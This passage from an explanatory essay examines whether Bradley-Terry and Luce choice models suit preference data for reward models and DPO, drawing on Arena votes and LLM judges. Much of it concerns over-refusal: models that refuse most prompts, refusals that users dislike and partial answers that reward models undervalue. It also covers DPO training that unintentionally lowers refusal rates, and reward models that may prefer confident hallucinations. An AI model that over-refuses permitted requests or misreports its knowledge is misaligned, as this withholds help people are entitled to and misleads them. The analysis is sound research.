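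There is less evidence from people. In PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated two to four answers shown on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the choice. After allowing for each model's average, ratings were more correlated between two versions of one model (0.50) than between unrelated models (0.14), as they would be if the disturbances were correlated.

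The results for choices were less clear. Adding another version of S1 shifted the log odds by 0.17, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.39. Adding a different size of S1 shifted them by −0.03, and adding another model from the same lab shifted them by 0.04. The only clear result was for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, with a shift of 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). PRISM contains only two version pairs, which is too few to tell whether that result is typical.

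### From scores for models to rewards for responses

The Arena results don't carry over directly to reward models, because an Arena score describes a model across many prompts, while a reward describes one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues caution that the multipliers could come partly from pooling votes across prompts and voters. The multipliers didn't disappear when they fitted separate scores for 20 topics, but prompts within a topic still differ, and most Arena prompts receive only one vote.

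They do suggest the effect might extend to responses, since two samples from one policy for the same prompt are often near-copies. Reward models and DPO would then overstate the gaps between such samples relative to gaps between answers from different sources. If every pair in the data came from one policy and had the same multiplier, only the scale of the rewards would change. Mixing sources would be a bigger problem, because the same reward gap would correspond to different win rates for different kinds of pairs.

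One test of this used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The model estimated a separate quality for each summary from all of that summary's comparisons. Pairs of summaries from the same policy had a k of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to pairs of one human summary and one model summary.

Other results from the same data cast doubt on that figure. The training and validation parts of the dataset, fitted separately, gave 1.02 and 1.08, with intervals that included 1. The combined estimate is higher than both, which is odd and suggests that it depends on other assumptions in the model. The multiplier also fell as summaries became more similar in meaning, and a more precise calculation raised k for unrelated models to 1.15. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

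### Limited attention as a rival explanation

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains failures of the product rule by how closely people examine what they compare. In his model, the log odds for a pair are

η + β × (difference in reward)

where β measures attention to the relevant difference and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer. An even split of votes may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few annotators notice. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, Bradley-Terry still fits and only the scale of the rewards changes. If β varies between pairs, the product rule usually fails.

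When the independence assumption fails, Bradley-Terry can rank responses in the wrong order even if most annotators prefer the better response in every pair. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious only next to B. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

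Xing also tested the product rule on Arena votes, using only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. He split the observed log odds into a part that some set of scores can produce and a remainder made up of cycles among models. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the variation. In 2,000 simulated datasets that obeyed Bradley-Terry, it averaged 2.5% from sampling noise alone and reached 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of them.

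This is good evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for noise, Bradley-Terry loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, and a vote can carry at most 1 bit. The evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted a tie as half a win for each model. He notes that combining votes from different people and prompts could also produce the cycles.

Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention predicts the wrong pattern for near-copies, because votes should be closer to even when two answers are hard to tell apart. This objection holds if similar answers are harder to compare. But if two answers have the same structure, their one difference might be easy to spot, which would raise β. Since Xing's model allows any β for each pair, the Arena votes restrict the limited-attention explanation but don't rule it out.

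More votes of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and habit, because for any set of rewards, some choice of β and η fits the data perfectly. He suggests recording how long annotators take. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times indicated the size of the difference in a way that a single choice did not. It is unknown whether this works for long written answers, since reading time also depends on length.

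### Language models as choosers

Language models' choices matter too, because developers increasingly use the models as annotators. Within one prompt, the softmax fixes the odds between any two possible next tokens regardless of the other tokens' scores. But adding an option to a menu changes the prompt, which can change all the scores, so a language model's choices need not satisfy IIA across menus.

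Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare items in pairs. The four tasks, with 50 items each, asked which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They showed each model every pair several times in each order with each of four versions of the prompt.

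Researchers tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Bradley-Terry always satisfies this condition, as does any model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise. The tested models' choices violated it by more than sampling noise would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant in all of these combinations when the researchers compared only choices made with the same prompt wording and order (p < 0.01).

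Some violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The condition can also fail without a cycle. In the earlier nested logit example, A beats its near-copy B by 4 to 1, B ties with an outside response, and A beats the outside response by only 2 to 1. The order is consistent, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the last ratio to be at least 4 to 1. The test therefore rules out a single ranking with independent noise, but not one with correlated noise.

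Chawla and colleagues propose instead that each model switches between several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models and tested it on held-out pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5.

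On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices placed Denver third by size among the cities in the set, but the most common ranking placed it 41st. The higher counts of rankings are less certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but became less reliable with five. Correlated noise could also produce similar patterns.

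### A direct test of IIA

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either. A sensible investor would never pick it, and under IIA adding it shouldn't change the odds between the other two.

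For seven models with public weights, the researchers read these odds directly from the model's scores for the answer labels. For the other five, they used repeated answers or the probabilities that the provider reports. They also swapped the positions of the options to reduce the effect of position bias. Their IIA index is

2 / (1 + exp(D))

where D is the size of the change in log odds. It is 1 when the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as the change grows.

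The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If we treat each average as a single index value, the odds changed by factors of about 15 and 1.17. Even the smaller change is larger than the 10% shift that near-copies caused among the judges. But the added portfolio was a clearly worse option, so this experiment doesn't test Debreu's prediction about near-copies.

Some models also look less consistent on the index partly because their scores are spread further apart. Buchanan and Foster estimated that one extra point of expected return changed Gemma 4's log odds by about 1.5 but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.04. Among the seven models with public weights, those that responded more strongly to return generally had a lower IIA index. But Llama 3.1 8B's index rose to 0.948 after the researchers trained it to be almost indifferent to risk, even though it then responded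 about 25 times as strongly to return as before.

The order of the portfolios was much more stable than the odds. Every model preferred a portfolio with higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both, and between 86% and 100% of chains of three comparisons were consistent. This doesn't contradict the result from Chawla and colleagues, because Buchanan and Foster tested a weaker condition than strong stochastic transitivity, using only which option each model favoured in each pair. Portfolios described by their return and risk are also easier to compare consistently than jokes.

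A model can also give an answer outside the options offered. Buchanan and Foster measure this with a completeness index, the share of probability on the offered labels, such as A or B. The index was above 0.96 for ten of the twelve models, but 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the larger Llama model put about 24% of its probability on first tokens other than the offered labels. The index doesn't distinguish between a formatting mark, an explanation and an attempt to avoid the question.

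Under a softmax, keeping only valid answers and rescaling their probabilities doesn't change the odds between A and B within a prompt. But the analysis then excludes invalid answers, so a high consistency score describes only the valid choices the model made.

### Predictions for pairs that nobody compared

All of this evidence comes from options with plenty of data. The main Arena analysis included only pairs of models with at least 50 decisive votes, and Xing required 100. The seven language models compared all pairs of 50 items repeatedly, and the investment experiment either read a model's probabilities directly or sampled many answers.

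Of these studies, Bakshi and colleagues' comes closest to testing an unsampled response. They held out all votes on a fifth of the model pairs and predicted the results from votes on other pairs. In the 2023–24 data, the actual log odds between related models were about 9% larger than ordinary Bradley-Terry predicted, the same error as when some votes on the pair were available. Together with the slope of 0.99 for unrelated models, this suggests that the product rule can give useful predictions for two options that have never been compared directly.

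But both models in a held-out pair had many votes against other opponents. A response that no annotator has seen has no votes at all, so the error in its predicted odds could be far larger than 9%.

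## Do the assumptions hold for refusals and rare completions?

If a policy almost always refuses a certain kind of prompt, its samples contain little evidence about whether annotators want it to refuse. Suppose it refuses 98% of the time, and a developer draws two responses to each prompt independently. Among 1,000 pairs, about 960 would contain two refusals, about 39 would contain a refusal and an answer, and most likely none would contain two answers.

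### What a Luce model can learn from these pairs

The 960 pairs of refusals determine only how refusals compare with each other. All the direct evidence about refusing versus answering comes from the 39 mixed pairs. If annotators prefer the refusal in 27 of them, the estimated preference rate for refusals is 69%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 84%. If they prefer it in all 39, the fitted weights of the answers go to zero, and the mixed pairs don't rank one answer above another.

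Developers usually pool evidence over many prompts, but the mixed pairs then come mostly from prompts that the policy sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Suppose it refuses half of the prompts 98% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Mixed pairs make up 3.92% of the pairs in the first half and 50% in the second, so 93% of all mixed pairs come from the second half. A reward model then learns when to favor refusing mainly from these borderline prompts, and has to extrapolate to the prompts that the policy nearly always refuses.

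Pairs of refusals can also change the rewards of answers, because refusals and answers share features. Suppose the reward is a linear function of length alone, and annotators prefer a 60-word refusal to a 20-word one 70% of the time. The reward then rises by 0.85 for every 40 words. A 300-word answer gets a reward 5.1 higher than the 60-word refusal, so the model predicts that the answer would win 99% of their comparisons, even if no annotator has compared a refusal with an answer. A real reward model uses many more features, and pairs of a refusal and an answer would correct some of the error, but here they make up only 4% of the data.

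Frequent refusals can determine how two answers rank. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a full answer first, a partial answer second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. These are the same preferences as in the earlier example with three colors, where the order of blue and red depended on whether green made up more than 20% of the samples. If we treat all refusals as one response, Bradley-Terry ranks the full answer first when the policy refuses 10% of the time, but ranks the partial answer first when it refuses 98% of the time, even though 60% of annotators prefer the full answer to the partial one in both cases.

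### Why refusals strain the independence assumption

Many refusals are near-copies of each other. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons that language models give when they refuse. Overall, 23% of refusals gave no reason, but the share was much higher for three older models (92% for GPT-4o, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 68% for Llama 3.1 70B). Refusals from these three models often followed a template. The newer models gave reasons more often, so the similarity of refusals depends partly on the model.

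On larger menus, annotators split their votes among near-identical responses. Suppose annotators who want a refusal don't care which one they get, and those who want an answer don't care which answer. Then Xu and colleagues' formula for menus of four applies. If the policy refuses 98% of the time, a Luce model ranks refusals above answers only if more than 74% of annotators want a refusal, because a menu that includes an answer usually also has three refusals, so the votes for refusing are split three ways.

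Two refusals can also compete closely when they are worded quite differently. An annotator who thinks a request is dangerous tends to prefer any refusal to any answer, and one who thinks it is harmless tends to do the opposite. In random utility terms, the disturbances of all the refusals to that prompt are correlated because they all depend on the annotator's view of the harm. A method that groups responses by similar wording would miss this correlation.

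### The no-choice option in consumer research

Market researchers often show people several products and let them choose "none of these", called the no-choice or opt-out option. A refusal is similar because an annotator who picks it rejects all the answers offered.

Two consumer studies published in 2006 found little systematic violation of IIA when researchers added or removed a no-choice option. Luce's model predicts this result, but so does a nested logit that puts the products in one group and the no-choice option in another, because removing an option from outside a group doesn't change the odds within it.

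Luce's model and the nested logit make different predictions about how adding another answer affects the share of people who choose a refusal. Suppose a refusal and an answer each have weight 1, so each gets half the choices. If we add a second answer with weight 1, the refusal's share falls to 33% under Luce's model. Under a nested logit with both answers in one group, it falls to 41% when the dissimilarity parameter λ is 0.5, and the predicted share approaches 50% as λ approaches 0. The nested prediction seems more plausible if the people who chose the refusal object to any answer at all.

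Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2008) list three models that researchers use for choice data with a no-choice option. The simplest treats the no-choice option as a product whose attributes are all zero, and an extended version gives it its own constant. The third is the nested logit. *D-optimal conjoint choice designs with no-choice options for a nested logit model* (2010) calls the nested logit appropriate for experiments with a no-choice option. Both papers are about designing efficient experiments, so they are not evidence that the nested logit predicts choices better.

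Researchers can also use a dual-response design, in which people first choose the best product and then say whether they would take it or prefer nothing. This records which product they liked best, which a single question misses when they pick "none of these". In simulations, the extra answer makes the estimates more precise. Annotators could likewise pick the better of two responses and then compare it with a refusal.

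The analogy has a weak point, because people who prefer a refusal may also judge the answers differently, whereas people who opt out of buying yogurt may have much the same taste in yogurt as everyone else. Suppose 40% of annotators consider a request harmful and choose a refusal over a full or a partial answer. The other 60% choose the full answer three times out of four, so the full answer gets 45% of all choices and the partial one gets 15%. If we remove the refusal and the cautious annotators all switch to the partial answer, its share rises to 55%. The odds of the full answer against the partial one then fall from 3 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, which contradicts both Luce's model and the nested logit described above.

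Campbell and Erdem (2018) write in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments* that researchers have paid too little attention to how to model opting out, particularly in health studies. Refusals are more complicated than a "none of these" option because their wording can vary and can include an explanation. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), average satisfaction with infrequent refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the refusals came with explanations.

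### How people and model judges vote on refusals

The largest body of direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled responses and applied it to 49,938 pairs. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite something the model can't do or doesn't know. It also identifies disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but still tries to answer.

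In a companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The table shows the results for human and AI judges.

| Response | Share of all responses | Users: win | Users: loss | Users: tie | GPT-4o: win | Llama 3 70B: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.1% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 46% | 50% |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 46% | 49% |
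| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 44% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 31% | 27% |

Some refusals were paired with other refusals or disclaimers. Against ordinary answers alone, ethical refusals won only 4% of votes and technical refusals 13%.

How low a refusal ranks depends heavily on how the analyst counts ties. If we drop them, ethical refusals win at odds of 8 to 51, which corresponds to a reward difference of −1.85. If we count each tie as half a win, the odds are 28.5 to 71.5 and the difference is −0.92, half as large. Under the softmax, the choice would greatly change how much a policy avoids refusing.

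How refusals rank also depends on who judges them. GPT-4o gave ethical refusals 31 wins for every 50 losses, so a reward model trained on its choices would place them much closer to ordinary answers than one trained on users' votes. After controlling for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing response, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama 3. The two model judges were more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals, which suggests that their safety training influenced their choices.

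The prompt also made some difference. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals as potentially unsafe. Refusals won 11% of votes on these prompts and 7% on the others. The win rate was 15% for requests about illicit activity but only 5% for violent content, although Pasch warns against reading much into individual categories. The refusal's wording mattered more. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with a 1.6-point higher win rate.

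Arena voters choose to take part, and they judge responses to their own questions. Annotators told to look for harm may produce the opposite result, as the harmlessness labels in the HH-RLHF experiments suggest.

The effect of a refusal also varies among ordinary users. A model with random sampling sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, so Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, seven showed a clear drop after a refusal, of 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The drop after GPT-4o's refusals was among the largest in general traffic, but was only 2.9 points in a sample with many risky prompts.

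Kireyev also had little mixed evidence, because Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answers for a precise comparison. His estimates rely on refusals and answers to similar prompts being otherwise comparable. A user who sends another message may be satisfied or may be retrying the request that the model refused.

People may prefer a false answer to a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports that satisfaction was highest for genuine answers, lower for hallucinations (made-up answers) and lowest for refusals. If annotators who don't check facts have similar preferences, a reward model trained on their choices will rank an honest "I don't know" below a confident hallucination. This ranking would be wrong even if the independence assumption held.

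None of these studies varies the menu around a refusal. The Arena shows two responses at a time, and Kireyev's users saw one. The results measure how often refusals win but don't test whether IIA holds for them. A basic test would measure how the odds of choosing an answer over a refusal change when a reworded copy of the original refusal is added to the pair. If the odds double, as they do with identical buses, about 160 choices from each menu would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting smaller violations would take far more choices.

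Whether the assumptions hold matters for studies that use pairwise votes to predict choices in larger markets. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) fits a discrete choice model to Arena votes and uses it to predict market shares under different moderation policies. It predicts that if all models had the same policy, the market could become more concentrated, because less capable open models would no longer attract users whose risky prompts the stricter models refuse. Such predictions depend on how users substitute among many models, and pairwise votes can't fully determine this without further assumptions.

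### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Training a language model directly on pairs of similar refusals can do harm. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, the drop in the chosen response's probability during training. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

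Their simplest experiments used one-word responses and one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose the most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never". Given this setup, the drops can't be explained by interference from other prompts or by the difficulty of representing long responses.

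A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's scores for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 3, 2 and 0, and all three depend on one internal number that measures disagreement. Raising that number by 1 adds 2 to the score of "No" and 3 to the score of "Never", and subtracts 2 from the score of "Yes". Training needs "No" to gain on "Never", and if it can change only this number, it has to lower it. A drop of 1 has these effects:

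| Response | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 71% | 1 | 26% |
| Never | 2 | 26% | −1 | 4% |
| Yes | 0 | 4% | 2 | 71% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 2.7 to 7.4, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Yes", which appeared in no comparison, is now the most likely response.

A real model has thousands of internal numbers, and each word has a coefficient for each of them. Razin and colleagues prove that when training starts to favor one word over another, the words that gain most are those whose coefficients line up with the difference between the two words' coefficients. If the chosen and rejected words have nearly the same meaning, most of that meaning cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference may line up with an unrelated word or an opposite one. Training also adjusts the coefficients themselves,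 which the example leaves out.

For longer responses, the result also depends on the internal numbers at each position in the text. Let S(w) be the sum of these lists of numbers over all positions in the chosen response, and S(l) the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = S(w) · S(l) − S(w) · S(w)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If S(w) is (3, 1) and S(l) is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If S(l) is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means that the responses are more similar in the way that matters here, and predicts a larger loss of probability for the chosen one. Long rejected responses tend to raise the score, so a second version divides by length, which amounts to using averages instead of sums.

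To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in a public preference dataset. They then took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the lowest groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a simpler measure of internal similarity predicted the losses.

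In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe prompts more often. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, always labelled a refusal as better than an answer, and used an existing reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. More than 70% of prompts produced two refusals. If each model had refused every prompt at its average rate (74% for one and 81% for the other), only about 55% and 65% of prompts would have done so. The models probably refused some prompts nearly every time and others rarely, which leaves fewer pairs with one refusal and one answer than the average rates suggest.

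After DPO training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The labels never favored an answer over a refusal, and the training had no competing goal such as helpfulness.

This happened because the network's shared parameters made comparisons between refusals affect answers too, much as the length feature did in the earlier example. The annotators did not violate IIA. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of answers.

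Discarding data was the most effective remedy. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall. Pairs that compared a refusal with an answer tended to have low scores, so the filter favored them. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also kept the refusal rate from falling, but increased refusals less. Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models avoided displacement altogether.

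These experiments used two fairly small models. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, since DPO often works well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a similar drop, but that drop alone doesn't show that refusals would turn into harmful answers.

### Telling thin data from a false assumption

A rare response can have the wrong rank because few annotators have compared it or because the choice model is wrong. More comparisons reduce only the first kind of error.

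For many rare responses, sparse data is a more likely problem than a violation of the independence assumption. For example, the rare warning that the wrong cleaner will ruin wool is neither a near-copy of the usual advice nor a way of declining to answer, so there is no particular reason to expect it to violate the assumption. A few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to rank it reasonably well.

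Partial compliance, which means giving general information about a sensitive topic without details that someone could act on, is a harder case. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), it cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals, but the nine language models tested rarely produced it and the six reward models undervalued it. The reward models may undervalue it because annotators rarely see such responses and so can't often reward them. Annotators may also disagree about it, or the reward models may have learned from annotators with stricter instructions than the study's participants.

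In *Let Them Down Easy!*'s regressions, response type accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, and the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. So partial compliance could be worth sampling even when the developer can't tell why someone is asking.

A developer could check for a false assumption by having annotators compare full answers, partial answers, and refusals in pairs. Suppose partial answers beat refusals at odds of 4 to 1, and full answers beat refusals at 2 to 1. The product rule predicts that partial answers beat full ones at 2 to 1. If the actual odds stay close to even after thousands of comparisons, no single set of weights fits, and collecting more of the same pairs won't help. If the odds come out at 2 to 1, the model works for pairs, but the developer would still have to vary which responses are offered together to test IIA.

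### Remedies

The most direct way to get more data on rare responses is to sample them deliberately. A policy that refuses 98% of the time gives an answer once in 50 draws on average, and drawing 50 responses usually costs much less than one human judgement. If all 1,000 pairs contain one refusal and one answer, instead of only 39, the standard error of the estimated preference for refusing falls to about a fifth. Luce's model needs no correction for this sampling as long as the developer sets the menu before the annotator chooses. But if the model is wrong, changing the mix of pairs can change the ranking, as it did for the full and partial answers.

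Rarer responses take more effort to collect. The developer can ask another model to write them or instruct the policy to do so, but the results may differ from what the policy would produce after further training. Kireyev points out that deliberately answering risky prompts in a live product to measure the effect of refusing is an ethical burden. Showing such answers only to trained annotators avoids giving them to the people who asked, although the annotators still have to read them.

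Contrasting pairs address displacement as well as thin data. A developer who can label refusals reliably could select mixed pairs directly, while the CHES score also works for responses with no obvious categories. However, as with gibberish and a good answer, if one response nearly always wins, the comparison reveals little about the size of the gap. Partial answers can help because their comparisons with refusals and with full answers are less one-sided. Discarding all pairs of similar responses would remove the only direct evidence about which refusal is best worded.

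Scoring separately whether to refuse and how to refuse would keep both kinds of evidence. The probability of choosing a particular refusal i then becomes

P(i) = P(refuse) × P(i given a refusal)

Mixed pairs determine the first factor, and pairs of refusals determine the second. If the two scores don't share parameters, a preference for a polite refusal over a curt one can't lower the estimated preference for refusing. The nested logit and the dual-response question have the same two steps. Among 1,000 ordinary pairs, only 39 would still inform the first factor, so the developer would also need extra mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues did not test such a split, so it is only a plausible remedy for the problem they found.

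It also requires accurate labels. Pasch's classifier, which sorts responses into five types, was right 88% of the time, and the two automatic judges in Kireyev's study agreed on 89% of responses. When answers are rare, even a much better classifier could produce a set of supposed answers that are mostly refusals. Suppose it mislabels 5% of refusals as answers and 5% of answers as refusals. If the policy refuses 98% of the time, 4.9% of all responses would be refusals labeled as answers and 1.9% would be answers labeled correctly, so about 72% of the supposed answers would be refusals. A person would have to check the supposed answers before they went into mixed pairs.
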